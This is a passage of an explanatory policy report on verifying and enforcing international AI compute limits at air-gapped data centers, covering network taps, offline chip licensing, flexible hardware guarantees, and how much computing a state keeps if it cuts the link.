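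The host can also withhold a record that it can't forge. Because it holds the drive, it can claim that the drive failed or refuse to hand it over. It is most likely to withhold records that show a violation. A verifier can treat a missing record as a failed check, but only if the rules say so and it knows that the record should exist. It can know this from numbered entries and hashes that have already left the site. Without them, the verifier can't tell whether a log was withheld or the chip was switched off for the month.

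### Isolation as part of an agreement

Some verification designs require the cluster to be isolated. Cankaya's is for rival states, such as the United States and China, that have agreed to limit AI but don't trust each other's hardware. They are unlikely to rely on keys and certificates from a company based in one of them, so Cankaya would have the verifier monitor the cables instead.

The verifier installs network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, on the links that connect the AI chips to users and the rest of the data center. The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes out of the building. The host keeps its own copy of the traffic and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps send out nothing else.

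Later, the verifier sends in a challenge over a one-way link, naming some of the hashes. The host must then supply the matching data to an air-gapped evaluation room in the same data center. The room has at least three computer systems, including one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each reruns the computation and checks it against the agreed rules, such as a requirement that the model be on an approved list. A result leaves the room only if the systems agree.

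Under this arrangement, a host fails a challenge if it withholds or can't produce the data behind the challenged hash. A rerun that gives a different output leads to an investigation instead, since the cause may be a technical fault. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to tell faults from cheating, and Cankaya doesn't specify how.

The taps are useful only if nearly all traffic passes through them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys channels that bypass them, including sound, power cables and cooling water. In one experiment it cites, radio signals from ordinary memory chips carried 100,000 bits per second through a 15 cm concrete wall. The verifier therefore wants the cluster sealed, except for the tapped links, with metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and unannounced inspections.

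The seal doesn't have to be perfect, because at 5,000 bits per second a host would need more than three years to smuggle out a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, though it based this estimate on three weeks of research.

A host that disconnects its cluster on its own decides where the boundary runs, and may keep a secret line to another cluster. No taps record the traffic, so the verifier has no hashes to challenge later. Under Cankaya's design, hashes leave the site continuously, and the verifier would notice if they stopped. A fully separated site could store the hashes in a sealed device for a courier to collect, but the verifier would then have to trust that the device stayed intact during weeks in the host's building.

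The design also suits running finished models better than training new ones. When a model is running, prompts and answers cross the tapped links, and the verifier can seal off units of a few hundred chips. For training, the verifier must seal a much larger unit, perhaps the whole cluster, or tap internal links that carry far more traffic. Cankaya wants a system that installers could deploy within weeks or months using existing parts, but nobody has yet built one of its components, a fixed-circuit device that strips hidden signals from network traffic.

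## Licenses and limits that work without a connection

Offline licensing can stop a chip without a live connection, whereas signed reports and logs can only show a verifier what happened at an isolated site.

### Live check-ins and license files

Nvidia sells software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines, and its licensing is a good example of a live check-in. According to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide*, each virtual machine borrows a license from a server when it starts. The loan lasts one day by default, but an administrator can set it from 10 minutes to 7 days. During the loan, the machine keeps working even if it loses contact with the server. A machine that can't get a license starts at full capability, but the software reduces its performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours.

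A one-week license loan would cover most network outages, but it wouldn't help a cluster that can never reach the license server. That cluster would slow down 20 minutes after its first start.

Researchers at CNAS and RAND proposed offline licensing for AI chips, which needs no network connection, in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues list three parts that any such scheme needs: the licenses, a meter that tracks use, and a way to throttle the chip when no valid license is left. Throttling need not stop the chip completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes RAND's version, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance, so a cluster of 10,000 unlicensed chips would have the computing power of 100 at full performance.

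### Petrie's firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of these controls that a chip company could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold. The chip must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, block rollback to older versions, and have some memory that the host can't easily rewrite. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 meets all three conditions.

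Each license is a small file with the ID of one chip, a license number, an allowance in clock cycles, and the regulator's signature. The chip handles it as follows:

1. When it starts, the chip looks in its local memory for a license.
2. It compares the device ID in the license with its own, so that a host can't use one license on thousands of chips.
3. It checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
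4. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. A host that swapped in a different key would invalidate the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and the chip wouldn't start.
5. It records the license number as used, and only then adds the allowance to its meter and begins work.
6. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

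In step 5, the chip must record the number before it begins work. Otherwise, a host could cut the power after work begins but before the chip records the number, then use the same license again.

A license could expire on a date instead, but then the chip would need the date. An isolated chip can't get the time from a trusted server, and the host could set an ordinary computer's clock back. Even Nvidia's commercial licensing can fail when a machine's clock is wrong. A protected clock with its own battery would solve this, but a firmware update can't add one. Every AI chip can already count its clock cycles, and most chips probably have several internal clocks. The firmware could compare these clocks to detect tampering, and the chip could discard its remaining allowance if the readings disagreed.

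Petrie also preferred counting cycles to counting arithmetic operations because the aim was to switch chips on or off, not to control what they compute. Cycles are also the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use.

The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off. To keep the allowance, it would need memory that it can rewrite but the host can't. With ordinary memory, a host could copy the stored allowance when it was full, run the chip until the allowance was nearly used up, and then restore the copy. Petrie accepted the loss for the sake of security.

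A host might try to disrupt the firmware check with a precisely timed change in voltage, though Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Installing flawed firmware could be cheaper. A chip accepts any signed version newer than the minimum recorded in its memory. If the manufacturer releases a version with a security hole and then fixes it, a chip that has received neither release can still install the flawed one. Air-gapped chips are likely to be in this position because their updates arrive late.

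### How long the licenses last

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. The paper doesn't give a clock speed, but at 1.7 GHz, a plausible figure for a current AI chip, the license would last:

10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A chip that ran continuously for five years would need about 270 of these licenses. It would have to record each one in one-time memory, a row of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore, so the count can only go up. Petrie guesses that existing chips have "maybe 10s or 100s of unused bits". With 100 bits, each license would have to last about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10^15 cycles.

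Restarts also use up bits, because the chip loses its allowance and has to load a new license. The table shows how much difference a restart every 30 days makes if each license uses one bit.

| Spare bits | License length needed to cover five years | How long the bits last with a restart every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 18 days | 4.1 years |
| 270 | 6.8 days | 4.4 years |
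| 2,000 | 22 hours | 5.0 years |

When the bits run out, the chip can't safely accept another license, so the scheme would hardly be worth having with only 10 spare bits. Longer licenses save bits, but they waste more allowance at each restart, and the regulator's refusal to issue another license takes longer to have an effect.

A new chip could have more memory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design with security blocks spread through the chip. In one version, each block has 2,000 write-once bits, enough for daily licenses over five years.

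### Getting licenses across the air gap

The operator of an air-gapped site collects the device IDs of its chips and sends them to the regulator. Petrie says this could be done by email or through a web portal. If the regulator approves the operator's use of the chips, it signs the licenses and passes them to the chip company for distribution. A staff member then carries the license files into the site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows for delivery on physical media.

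Even at 1 kB each, license files for 10,000 chips would total only 10 MB. Device IDs don't change, so the operator has to send them out only once, or not at all if the regulator recorded them when the chips were sold. After that, licenses can come in through a one-way gateway with no data leaving the site. Petrie's design is therefore one of the few controls that a strictly isolated site could accept without changing its security rules.

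Whoever signs the licenses decides which chips run. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a slow online process for signing licenses and a fast offline process in which the hardware meters use. It identifies the holder of the signing key as the governing authority, whatever the official arrangements. A thief with the key could license every chip that trusts it, and an isolated chip could not receive notice of the theft. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds that different batches of chips could trust different keys to limit the damage from a theft. It also recommends keeping backups in several places, because chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy of the key.

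### Stockpiling

A license that counts cycles has no expiry date. Suppose a regulator issues a 6.8-day license every week to a chip that the host switches on only half the time. After a year, the host would have about 25 unused licenses, enough to run the chip for almost six months. It couldn't transfer them to other chips, but if the regulator stopped issuing licenses, this chip would keep running until the unused ones ran out.

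Honest operators build up reserves too. A site that gets a delivery every three months needs at least three months of licenses in each one, and a careful operator will want some extra in case a delivery is late. A regulator that provides these reserves can no longer stop the chips quickly.

Petrie's remedy is to require proof of use. Before issuing more licenses, the regulator would ask for a signed report from the chip showing the highest license number it has used. The host can't fake use without losing allowances, because the chip marks a license as used only when it loads it, and a loaded allowance runs down or disappears when the power goes off. The report can travel by courier, but it has to leave the site, so a site that sends nothing out can't offer this proof. For such a site, the regulator would have to rely on inspections or issue fewer licenses at a time.

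### A fresh request at every start

Petrie describes a variant for chips that have no protected memory for recording used licenses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs it to create a license, and the chip accepts the license only if it matches the request. An old license can't match a new request, so the chip doesn't need to remember which licenses it has used. The owner also can't collect licenses for future starts, because the requests don't exist yet.

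Requiring a cluster to send the regulator a request after a power failure works well with a network connection, where the regulator can answer in seconds. At an isolated site, it brings back the dependence on contact that offline licensing was supposed to remove. If a courier needs two days in each direction, a one-second power failure would leave the cluster idle for four days. The requests also have to leave the site.

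The main version of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has this problem, since every security block starts with an allowance of zero and creates a new random number for each license. The paper suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or carried storage devices as a backup. Licenses that long give an operator time to deal with a broken cable, but a power cut erases the allowance.

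The version with 2,000 one-time bits avoids this problem because its blocks use their own ID and a license counter instead of a random number. The regulator can calculate these values in advance and sign licenses for future starts, so nothing has to leave the site. But the host can then stockpile licenses. The paper recommends mixing several kinds of block in one chip for security, and if any of them use random numbers, the chip will still need a reply from outside after each restart.

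A designer must therefore choose between predictable requests, which suit an air gap but allow stockpiling, and unpredictable ones, which prevent most stockpiling but require a round trip.

### A license server inside the site

A license server inside the air gap could give the chips quick replies without a connection to the regulator. Nvidia already offers something like this for its commercial software. Its *License System User Guide* describes a server that customers run in their own data center, "fully disconnected" from Nvidia's licensing portal. An administrator downloads a file of licenses from the portal and uploads it to the server by hand. Machines at the site then borrow licenses from the server over the internal network. In recent versions, the file is valid for three years from the download. For a machine with no network, Nvidia can provide a license file that works only on that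 machine.

Nvidia's *License Server Overview (Legacy)* also presents the local server as the option for offline and air-gapped sites. These licenses cover software features, not the chip's ability to run. For some uses, the software doesn't check for a license, and Nvidia relies on the contract alone.

A regulator could adapt the arrangement for AI chips. Suppose a courier delivers 90 days of allowance for 1,000 chips, or 90,000 chip-days, and the server lends it out one day at a time. After a power cut, each chip sends a new request to the server and resumes running within seconds, losing less than a day's allowance. Because every request is new, the chips don't use up one-time bits.

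The server would have to be much harder to attack than Nvidia's, which is ordinary software that customers can run in a virtual machine. A dishonest host could copy the virtual machine while it still had its full 90,000 chip-days, use them up, and restore the copy. The host could also look for the server's signing key. A regulator's server would therefore need sealed hardware with a counter that the host can't reset. The regulator could limit the damage by giving the server a signing certificate that covers only the chips at that site and must be replaced after a certain number of licenses.

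Pooling allowance also gives the host more freedom. The host could run all 1,000 chips for 90 days or 500 of them for 180 days, while licenses tied to individual chips would all run out at about the same time if the chips ran continuously. The regulator could stop the host from moving allowance between chips by having the server keep a separate account for each chip.

Even ordinary licensing can depend on an outside connection in ways that are easy to miss. Nvidia documents a fault in which air-gapped Windows machines can't obtain a license from a local server because they lack certain root certificates, which Windows normally gets through its updates. The administrator has to install them by hand. A regulator should test any licensing scheme on a cluster that has never had a connection, since one that was only recently disconnected may still have such files.

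### Progress since 2024

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year. Chip companies have moved more slowly. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware-based AI licensing as "nascent". In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed both off-switches and on-chip metering as technically plausible but without a working prototype. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design but doesn't report a test chip.

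The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor they already have. It shows that a company can sell chips that use license files to control which functions work. But Intel's customers have limited reason to attack the mechanism, since they would gain only a feature they could otherwise buy. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have far more to gain.

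Hardware versions will take longer than firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

### Fixed limits on linked chips

A fixed limit needs no permission at all. The most common proposal restricts how chips connect to each other.

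In what O'Gara and colleagues call the fixed-set approach, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. Chips in the same pod can exchange data at full speed, but their links to anything outside are slow. The limit works because running a model needs much less outside bandwidth than training one. A pod that produces 100,000 words or word fragments per second, at four bytes each, sends out only 0.4 MB per second, but pods that train a model together have to exchange corrections to all its weights.

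*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example based on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Each pod would have 128 H100s, the number that held each copy of the model during most of its training. The limit on a pod's outside links would be above what it needs to run models but below what it needs to train them. The paper describes its figures as illustrative and says that setting real ones would require working closely with AI developers.

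One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment, would limit chips to less than 1 GB per second outside the pod. Within a pod, an H100's fast links carry 900 GB per second. The effect of such a limit depends on whether the chips share one outside link or each have their own. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of corrections for this model is 810 GB. Sending it over a single shared link of 1 GB per second would take 13.5 minutes, and training requires many thousands of such exchanges. If each of the 128 chips had its own link at that speed, sending the set would take about 6 seconds, a much smaller obstacle.

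Fixed limits work in an air-gapped cluster, but they don't restrict how long a host can use its chips or what it does within one pod. They are also becoming less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. If pods exchange corrections once every 100 steps instead of every step, they need only a hundredth of the bandwidth. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than leading ones, but a limit built into a chip has to remain useful for as long as the chip does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* casts doubt on the long-term usefulness of such limits for this reason.

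Another weakness, according to O'Gara and colleagues, is that a host that tampered with just a few chips could use them to carry combined corrections between pods. With licensing, the host would have to defeat the control on every chip it wanted to use.

Repairs cause trouble for honest operators. If 5% of chips failed each year, a pod of 128 would lose about six. The remaining chips must not link with unknown chips, or the limit would have no effect, so they need a way to identify approved replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question. One solution is a signed message naming the new chip, but it would have to come from outside, so even a fixed limit may require occasional contact for repairs.

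An adjustable cap on the number of linked chips is more flexible. Each chip checks the identity of the chips it links to and counts them, and only a regulator can authorize a change in the maximum. The operator of an isolated cluster will bring in a message that raises the cap but has no reason to bring in one that lowers it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious idea is to give each AI chip a small companion processor that enforces whatever rules the parties have agreed on. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) sets out the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for the British research funding agency ARIA, develops it. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering.

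The design has two main parts. The guarantee processor monitors how the AI chip is used and checks this against the rules, and the secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from physical tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through the guarantee processor, which can block it. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for this is the network card, because a company other than the chip designer could build it.

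The guarantee processor can also limit the size of a cluster in another way, by encrypting the data its chip sends so that only approved chips can read it. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to. It can request them from an outside authority, which then learns how the cluster is arranged and can refuse permission. Or it can use a table stored at the site, which works without a connection but means the authority can't refuse individual jobs.

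Some rules, such as a limit on the total number of operations that go into a model, need no outside help while a job is running. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns the new result. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the chips send a log with a separate entry for each chip, so A can add its own 2,000 to B's 1,000 and get the correct total of 3,000. The log travels with the data over the cluster's internal links. For a million chips, it would take up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the data such clusters exchange.

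A host could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has approved the data or it is several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per job and a delay of three months, a host would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. The guarantee processor needs outside proof of the data's age, such as an auditor's signed statement or an entry in a public blockchain. An isolated site could bring in this proof by courier, but it would need to do so for every large new dataset.

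The enclosure is as important as the processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of damage, which is enough if inspectors can visit and the verifier only wants to know about past use. To restrain a host that has shut inspectors out, the enclosure has to detect the attack and disable the chip, for example by sending a destructive voltage through it. Petrie and Aarne believe states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though nobody outside those states knows what it would cost per chip.

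Developers have built a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, but it is far from the full design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip designers built the flexHEG processor into the AI chip itself, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Adding parts to existing hardware would be faster. Even so, *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that older chips will keep working for years with few or no guarantees.

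### Changing the rules behind an air gap

A rule that works without a connection still needs outside contact to change. Under FlexHEG, guarantee processors accept an update only if enough of the approved parties have signed it. If five governments were involved, for example, the rules might require three signatures. This prevents any one government from imposing its own rules, but it doesn't ensure that the update reaches an air-gapped cluster. A host that prefers the old rules can keep them by not bringing the update in.

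Petrie and Aarne's solution is to combine updates with licensing. Each license would specify the oldest version of the rules the chip may use. When a host loads its next license, the chip would stop working until it also has the required update. The host could refuse the update, but its chips would stop when the current license runs out. The license can arrive by any route, so this would work at an air-gapped site.

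The length of a license determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. If licenses last three months, a host can ignore a new rule for that long, or longer if it has saved up licenses. Shorter licenses let new rules take effect sooner but require more deliveries, and a failed delivery could stop a lawful site. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending frequent licenses through a one-way gateway that lets data in but not out, which removes most of the courier's work. A site that permits only carried media would need either long licenses or frequent visits.

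Some hosts will worry that a regulator could use the licenses to shut them down for political reasons. Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing every chip a minimum level of service, at reduced speed, that nobody can revoke. The level is hard to choose because setting it too high leaves the regulator little power, while setting it too low makes the guarantee worth little to the host. The guarantee would also be permanent, so if someone found a security hole in the minimum version, the regulator couldn't close it unless the host agreed to install the fix.

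## Choosing what chips do when a host state cuts the link

Suppose a state hosts 10,000 AI chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100, under an agreement that limits what it may train on them. The state then disconnects the cluster from every outside network and turns the inspectors away. Work can continue because the models, data and software are already on local storage. No challenge, license or update reaches the chips unless the state lets it in. The chips behave as their designers chose years earlier, for as long as the state can't change that behavior.

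The host state cuts the link openly, so nobody has to work out whether a cable has failed. The amount of computing the state gets from the chips afterward is what matters.

### What the cluster computes before it stops

A well-run cluster might get useful work out of 40% of an H100's peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. If all the chips run at this rate for t days after the disconnection, the state obtains:

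Operations = 10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 86,400 × t ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 × t

That comes to 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 7 days, 3.1 × 10^25 in 90 days and 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. The cluster would need 110 days to perform the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the cluster would pass that total on day 29. Training methods keep improving, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year.

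If the chips fail open, the state gets the whole year's total and can carry on into the next year. If they fail closed, they stop when their allowance runs out, so the length of the license sets the limit. Because the state chooses when to disconnect, it will wait until the chips have loaded new licenses. With 7-day licenses, that gives it 2.4 × 10^24 operations, compared with an average of 1.2 × 10^24 if it disconnected at a random moment. With 90-day licenses, it gets 3.1 × 10^25, about four-fifths of what training Llama 3.1 required.

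Stockpiled licenses would let the chips run longer. If the regulator had given the site a 30-day reserve against late deliveries on top of its 90-day licenses, the chips could run for 120 days and perform 4.1 × 10^25 operations. A state that had saved 25 weekly licenses by running its chips only half the time for a year could continue for 170 days and perform 5.9 × 10^25 operations. The state would have given up the same amount of computing to save those licenses, but it could now do that computing after the inspectors had gone.

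Larger clusters need shorter licenses. A regulator that will tolerate 10^25 operations after the link is cut can let licenses and reserves together last 29 days for 10,000 chips, but less than 3 days for 100,000. A courier could deliver new licenses to the smaller cluster in time but would struggle to do so for the larger one.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months in normal times, and that the authorities could shorten this interval when tension rises. However, the shorter interval also has to reach the chips. If a regulator waits for the crisis, the state could cut the link and still have up to three months of use left. The regulator therefore has to shorten the interval while the state is still cooperating, and the state may resent the change.

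### Responses short of a full stop

Designers can choose a response between letting the chips carry on and stopping them. The mildest is to alert the verifier and let the chips keep running. IAPS includes this among the possible responses to a failed location check, since regulators could use the result just to decide where to send investigators. The state could still perform its full 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. The verifier would also learn nothing new in this case, because the state has already announced the break by barring inspectors.

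A grace period works like a longer license. Suppose the chips expect a permission every 7 days and stop 30 days after a missed one. A state that disconnects just after a successful check can keep using the chips for 37 days, enough for 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The 30 extra days keep an honest site running if its cable breaks, but they give a hostile site the same extra computing time.

Another choice is to slow the chips down when the license ends. At 1% of normal speed, the cluster would perform 1.2 × 10^24 operations in the remaining 358 days of the year, half as many as in the first week. At 10%, it would perform 1.2 × 10^25, five times as many as in the first week. At any speed above about 2%, the cluster would perform more operations in the rest of the year than during the 7-day license. Even 1% is useful to a state that already has a finished model. Producing one word or word fragment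 takes about two operations per parameter, so at that speed a 405-billion-parameter model could in principle produce almost 50,000 of them per second. Memory limits would lower that figure, but the model could still serve a government office or a military staff.

Slowing the links between chips does not slow the computation on each chip. IAPS mentions this as a temporary measure until the owner shows that its activity is legitimate. If fast links remained only within groups of 128 chips, the cluster would split into 78 pods. Together the pods would still perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, but a single pod would perform only 1.6 × 10^24 in the 358 days after its license ended. The state could start training a model on the whole cluster in the first week, before the license ended, and continue in one pod, for a total of 4.0 × 10^24 operations.

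That figure holds only if pods can't usefully work together, and better methods for training over slow links would raise it. Petrie and colleagues describe another way around such limits. A developer can train several networks separately, each for certain kinds of input, and then route each question to the network that handles it best. Each chip would have access only to its own part of the system. Petrie and colleagues expect the smaller parts to make the whole less capable, though they don't say by how much. The limit also doesn't slow finished models, which all 78 pods could run at full speed.

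The table assumes that the state disconnects just after a renewal, has no saved licenses, and can't break the control.

| Response to lost contact | Operations in 7 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open, or alert only | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Stop after a 90-day license | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Weekly check, 30-day grace period, then stop | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
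| Stop after a 7-day license | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 10% speed after a 7-day license | 2.4 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 1% speed after a 7-day license | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Pods of 128 after a 7-day license | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 in all, 2.8 × 10^24 in one model | 1.3 × 10^26 in all, 4.0 × 10^24 in one model |

A guaranteed minimum service could also limit the kind of work a chip does instead of its speed. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which a chip with a lapsed license might work only in small clusters, or run only programs that the authorities have signed in advance, such as a particular model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. The host state's hospitals could then keep using an approved model while the state's training runs stopped. If the authorities signed most popular models, many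 chips might never need a license, and only developers would have to apply for one. But approvals would be permanent, even if a signed model later turned out to be dangerous.

Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, in which a state sets its own chips to follow certain rules for a fixed period and can't undo this early. Suppose it commits for a year and cuts the link after four months. The chips keep enforcing the rules without any contact for another eight months, and then the state is free of them. Under a license, the state would keep its computing at first and lose it later. The commitment gives other governments eight months to respond before any forbidden training starts, and it never gives a foreign regulator control over the state's chips. This may be the best option for rival states that will not accept a shutdown power, provided the chips can measure the period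 securely.

### How long a lock holds against its host

Every limit in the table works only if the state fails to break it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) introduced the scale of minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and argues that the defenses needed depend on the setting. IAPS expects basic security to be enough against a minimally adversarial host. It expects a covertly adversarial host to require exceptionally secure hardware or software, and an openly adversarial host to require provable security.

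A minimally adversarial host, such as a company with a large legitimate business, would probably not try to break the lock. It has little to gain from 10,000 unlocked chips, and it could lose its supplier and customers if it were caught. A tamper-evident seal would increase its fear of being caught, so even a modest lock could hold for as long as the regulator refused a license.

A covert host will spend more. The main threat considered in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. Such a project needs to unlock thousands of chips without leaks or marks that a later inspection would find. It would avoid an open break with the regulator, and would more likely report a fault and ask for longer licenses. The lock may hold for a long time in this case, partly because the host has to work slowly and quietly.

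The state in this case is openly adversarial. It has already barred the inspectors, so it has no reason to avoid breaking seals, and it can assign as many engineers as it likes. Only the physical difficulty of breaking the lock protects it. According to CNAS, companies don't usually design commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that existing chips are secure enough against such states. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers among the open challenges for chip licensing.

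*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* tries to make tampering harder by putting thousands of independent locks in each chip. An attacker would have to overcome locks throughout the chip without damaging the circuits around them, then repeat this on every other chip, whereas an attacker in ordinary computer security has to succeed only once. The paper estimates that 10,000 locks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Even so, it treats a state acting openly as its "ambitious" threat model.

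Nobody has published a reliable figure for how long a state would need to unlock the chips, so this example uses invented figures to show what matters. Suppose the chips stop after 7 days, and the state spends another 90 days finding a way to unlock them and then unlocks 100 a day. By the end of the year, the chips would have performed 7.8 × 10^25 operations, 62% of the total without a lock. If the state could unlock only 10 a day, they would have performed 1.5 × 10^25, or 12%.

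The time spent on each chip therefore matters at least as much as the time spent finding the method. This is also why Petrie puts the highest priority on preventing cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips. A firmware flaw could let a state unlock the whole cluster in a day. A state could also prepare by practicing on chips it bought for the purpose. If it had the method ready and could unlock 100 chips a day as soon as the licenses ended, it would get 1.1 × 10^26 operations in the year, only 14% fewer than without the lock.

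Older chips without locks are also a problem for fail-closed designs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that their share of the total will shrink, but a state can keep the ones it has. If the state in this case also had 2,000 chips of the same speed without locks, they would perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in a year, ten times what the 10,000 locked chips could do on a 7-day license.

### Refusal as a form of control

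The main argument for failing closed is that a regulator can refuse a license without access to the site. Petrie and colleagues consider a withheld license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a host can block any command to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* makes the same argument for chips in unknown, shielded places with no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls offline licensing a "pause button", because governments could use it to halt AI development on chips they had already allowed companies to sell.

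Other responses, such as sanctions, rely on the host's fear of consequences. Petrie and colleagues point out that a terrorist group may be indifferent to punishment and a powerful state may be able to withstand it. A fail-closed chip can constrain these hosts where sanctions may not, as long as its lock holds. Smaller states may also find an agreement more credible if a powerful member can't abandon it overnight. But a state that can make its own chips can leave out the controls, so the agreement could not bind every member forever.

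The same power makes the license issuer a target. A licensed chip has no receiver for a stop command, so an intruder can't switch off a cluster instantly. But an attacker who disabled the issuer for longer than the chips' allowance would stop every cluster that depended on it. With 7-day licenses, a week-long outage would stop clusters without reserves. Longer licenses would give the issuer more time to recover, but they would also let a hostile state keep computing for longer after cutting the link.

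An issuer could also misuse the power itself. A government that licenses an ally's chips could threaten to stop them during a trade dispute, and it would need neither troops nor a blockade to carry out the threat. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling chips would have significant potential for abuse, and suggest sharing the decision among several states. If n states can sign licenses and each license needs k signatures, then:

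Refusals needed to stop the chips = n − k + 1

If licenses need three signatures out of five, three states must refuse before the chips stop. If licenses need all five, any one state can stop the chips, which makes coercion easy. If one signature is enough, all five states must refuse, and a host that belongs to the group can license itself. A rule near the middle avoids both problems, but the members must be diverse enough that none can pressure the others into refusing.

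Rival states will also worry that a government might publicly refuse a license but secretly issue it, perhaps to its own military. Petrie and colleagues want issuers to be able to prove that they have issued no license for a given chip, so that other states know the chip is idle even if they can't inspect it. They note that this is harder than proving that a license exists, which only requires showing the license.

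### The dispute over kill switches

These concerns became public in the summer of 2025, though no AI chip on sale was known to have such a switch. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip sold to Chinese customers. China Daily (2025) reported that the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for "tracking and positioning" functions on exported chips. The regulator also said that American AI experts considered the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely to be mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Fortune (2025).

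In August, Nvidia went further in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement that rejected such controls in principle. Nvidia argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure, and that it would damage trust in American technology. It compared a hardware switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the program failed. Nvidia did accept optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

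CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the group doesn't want kill switches either. The bill of that name, which the group supports, expressly doesn't require one. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes it as one of three chip-security bills that the Senate was considering for its annual defense legislation. The group argues that a timed location check would be a visible software feature, and that a chip would keep working at full speed even after someone moved it. The check would not read the owner's data, whereas the Clipper Chip let the government do so. These arguments defend the bill well, but the control they defend fails open, so a state that cut the link would keep all of its computing.

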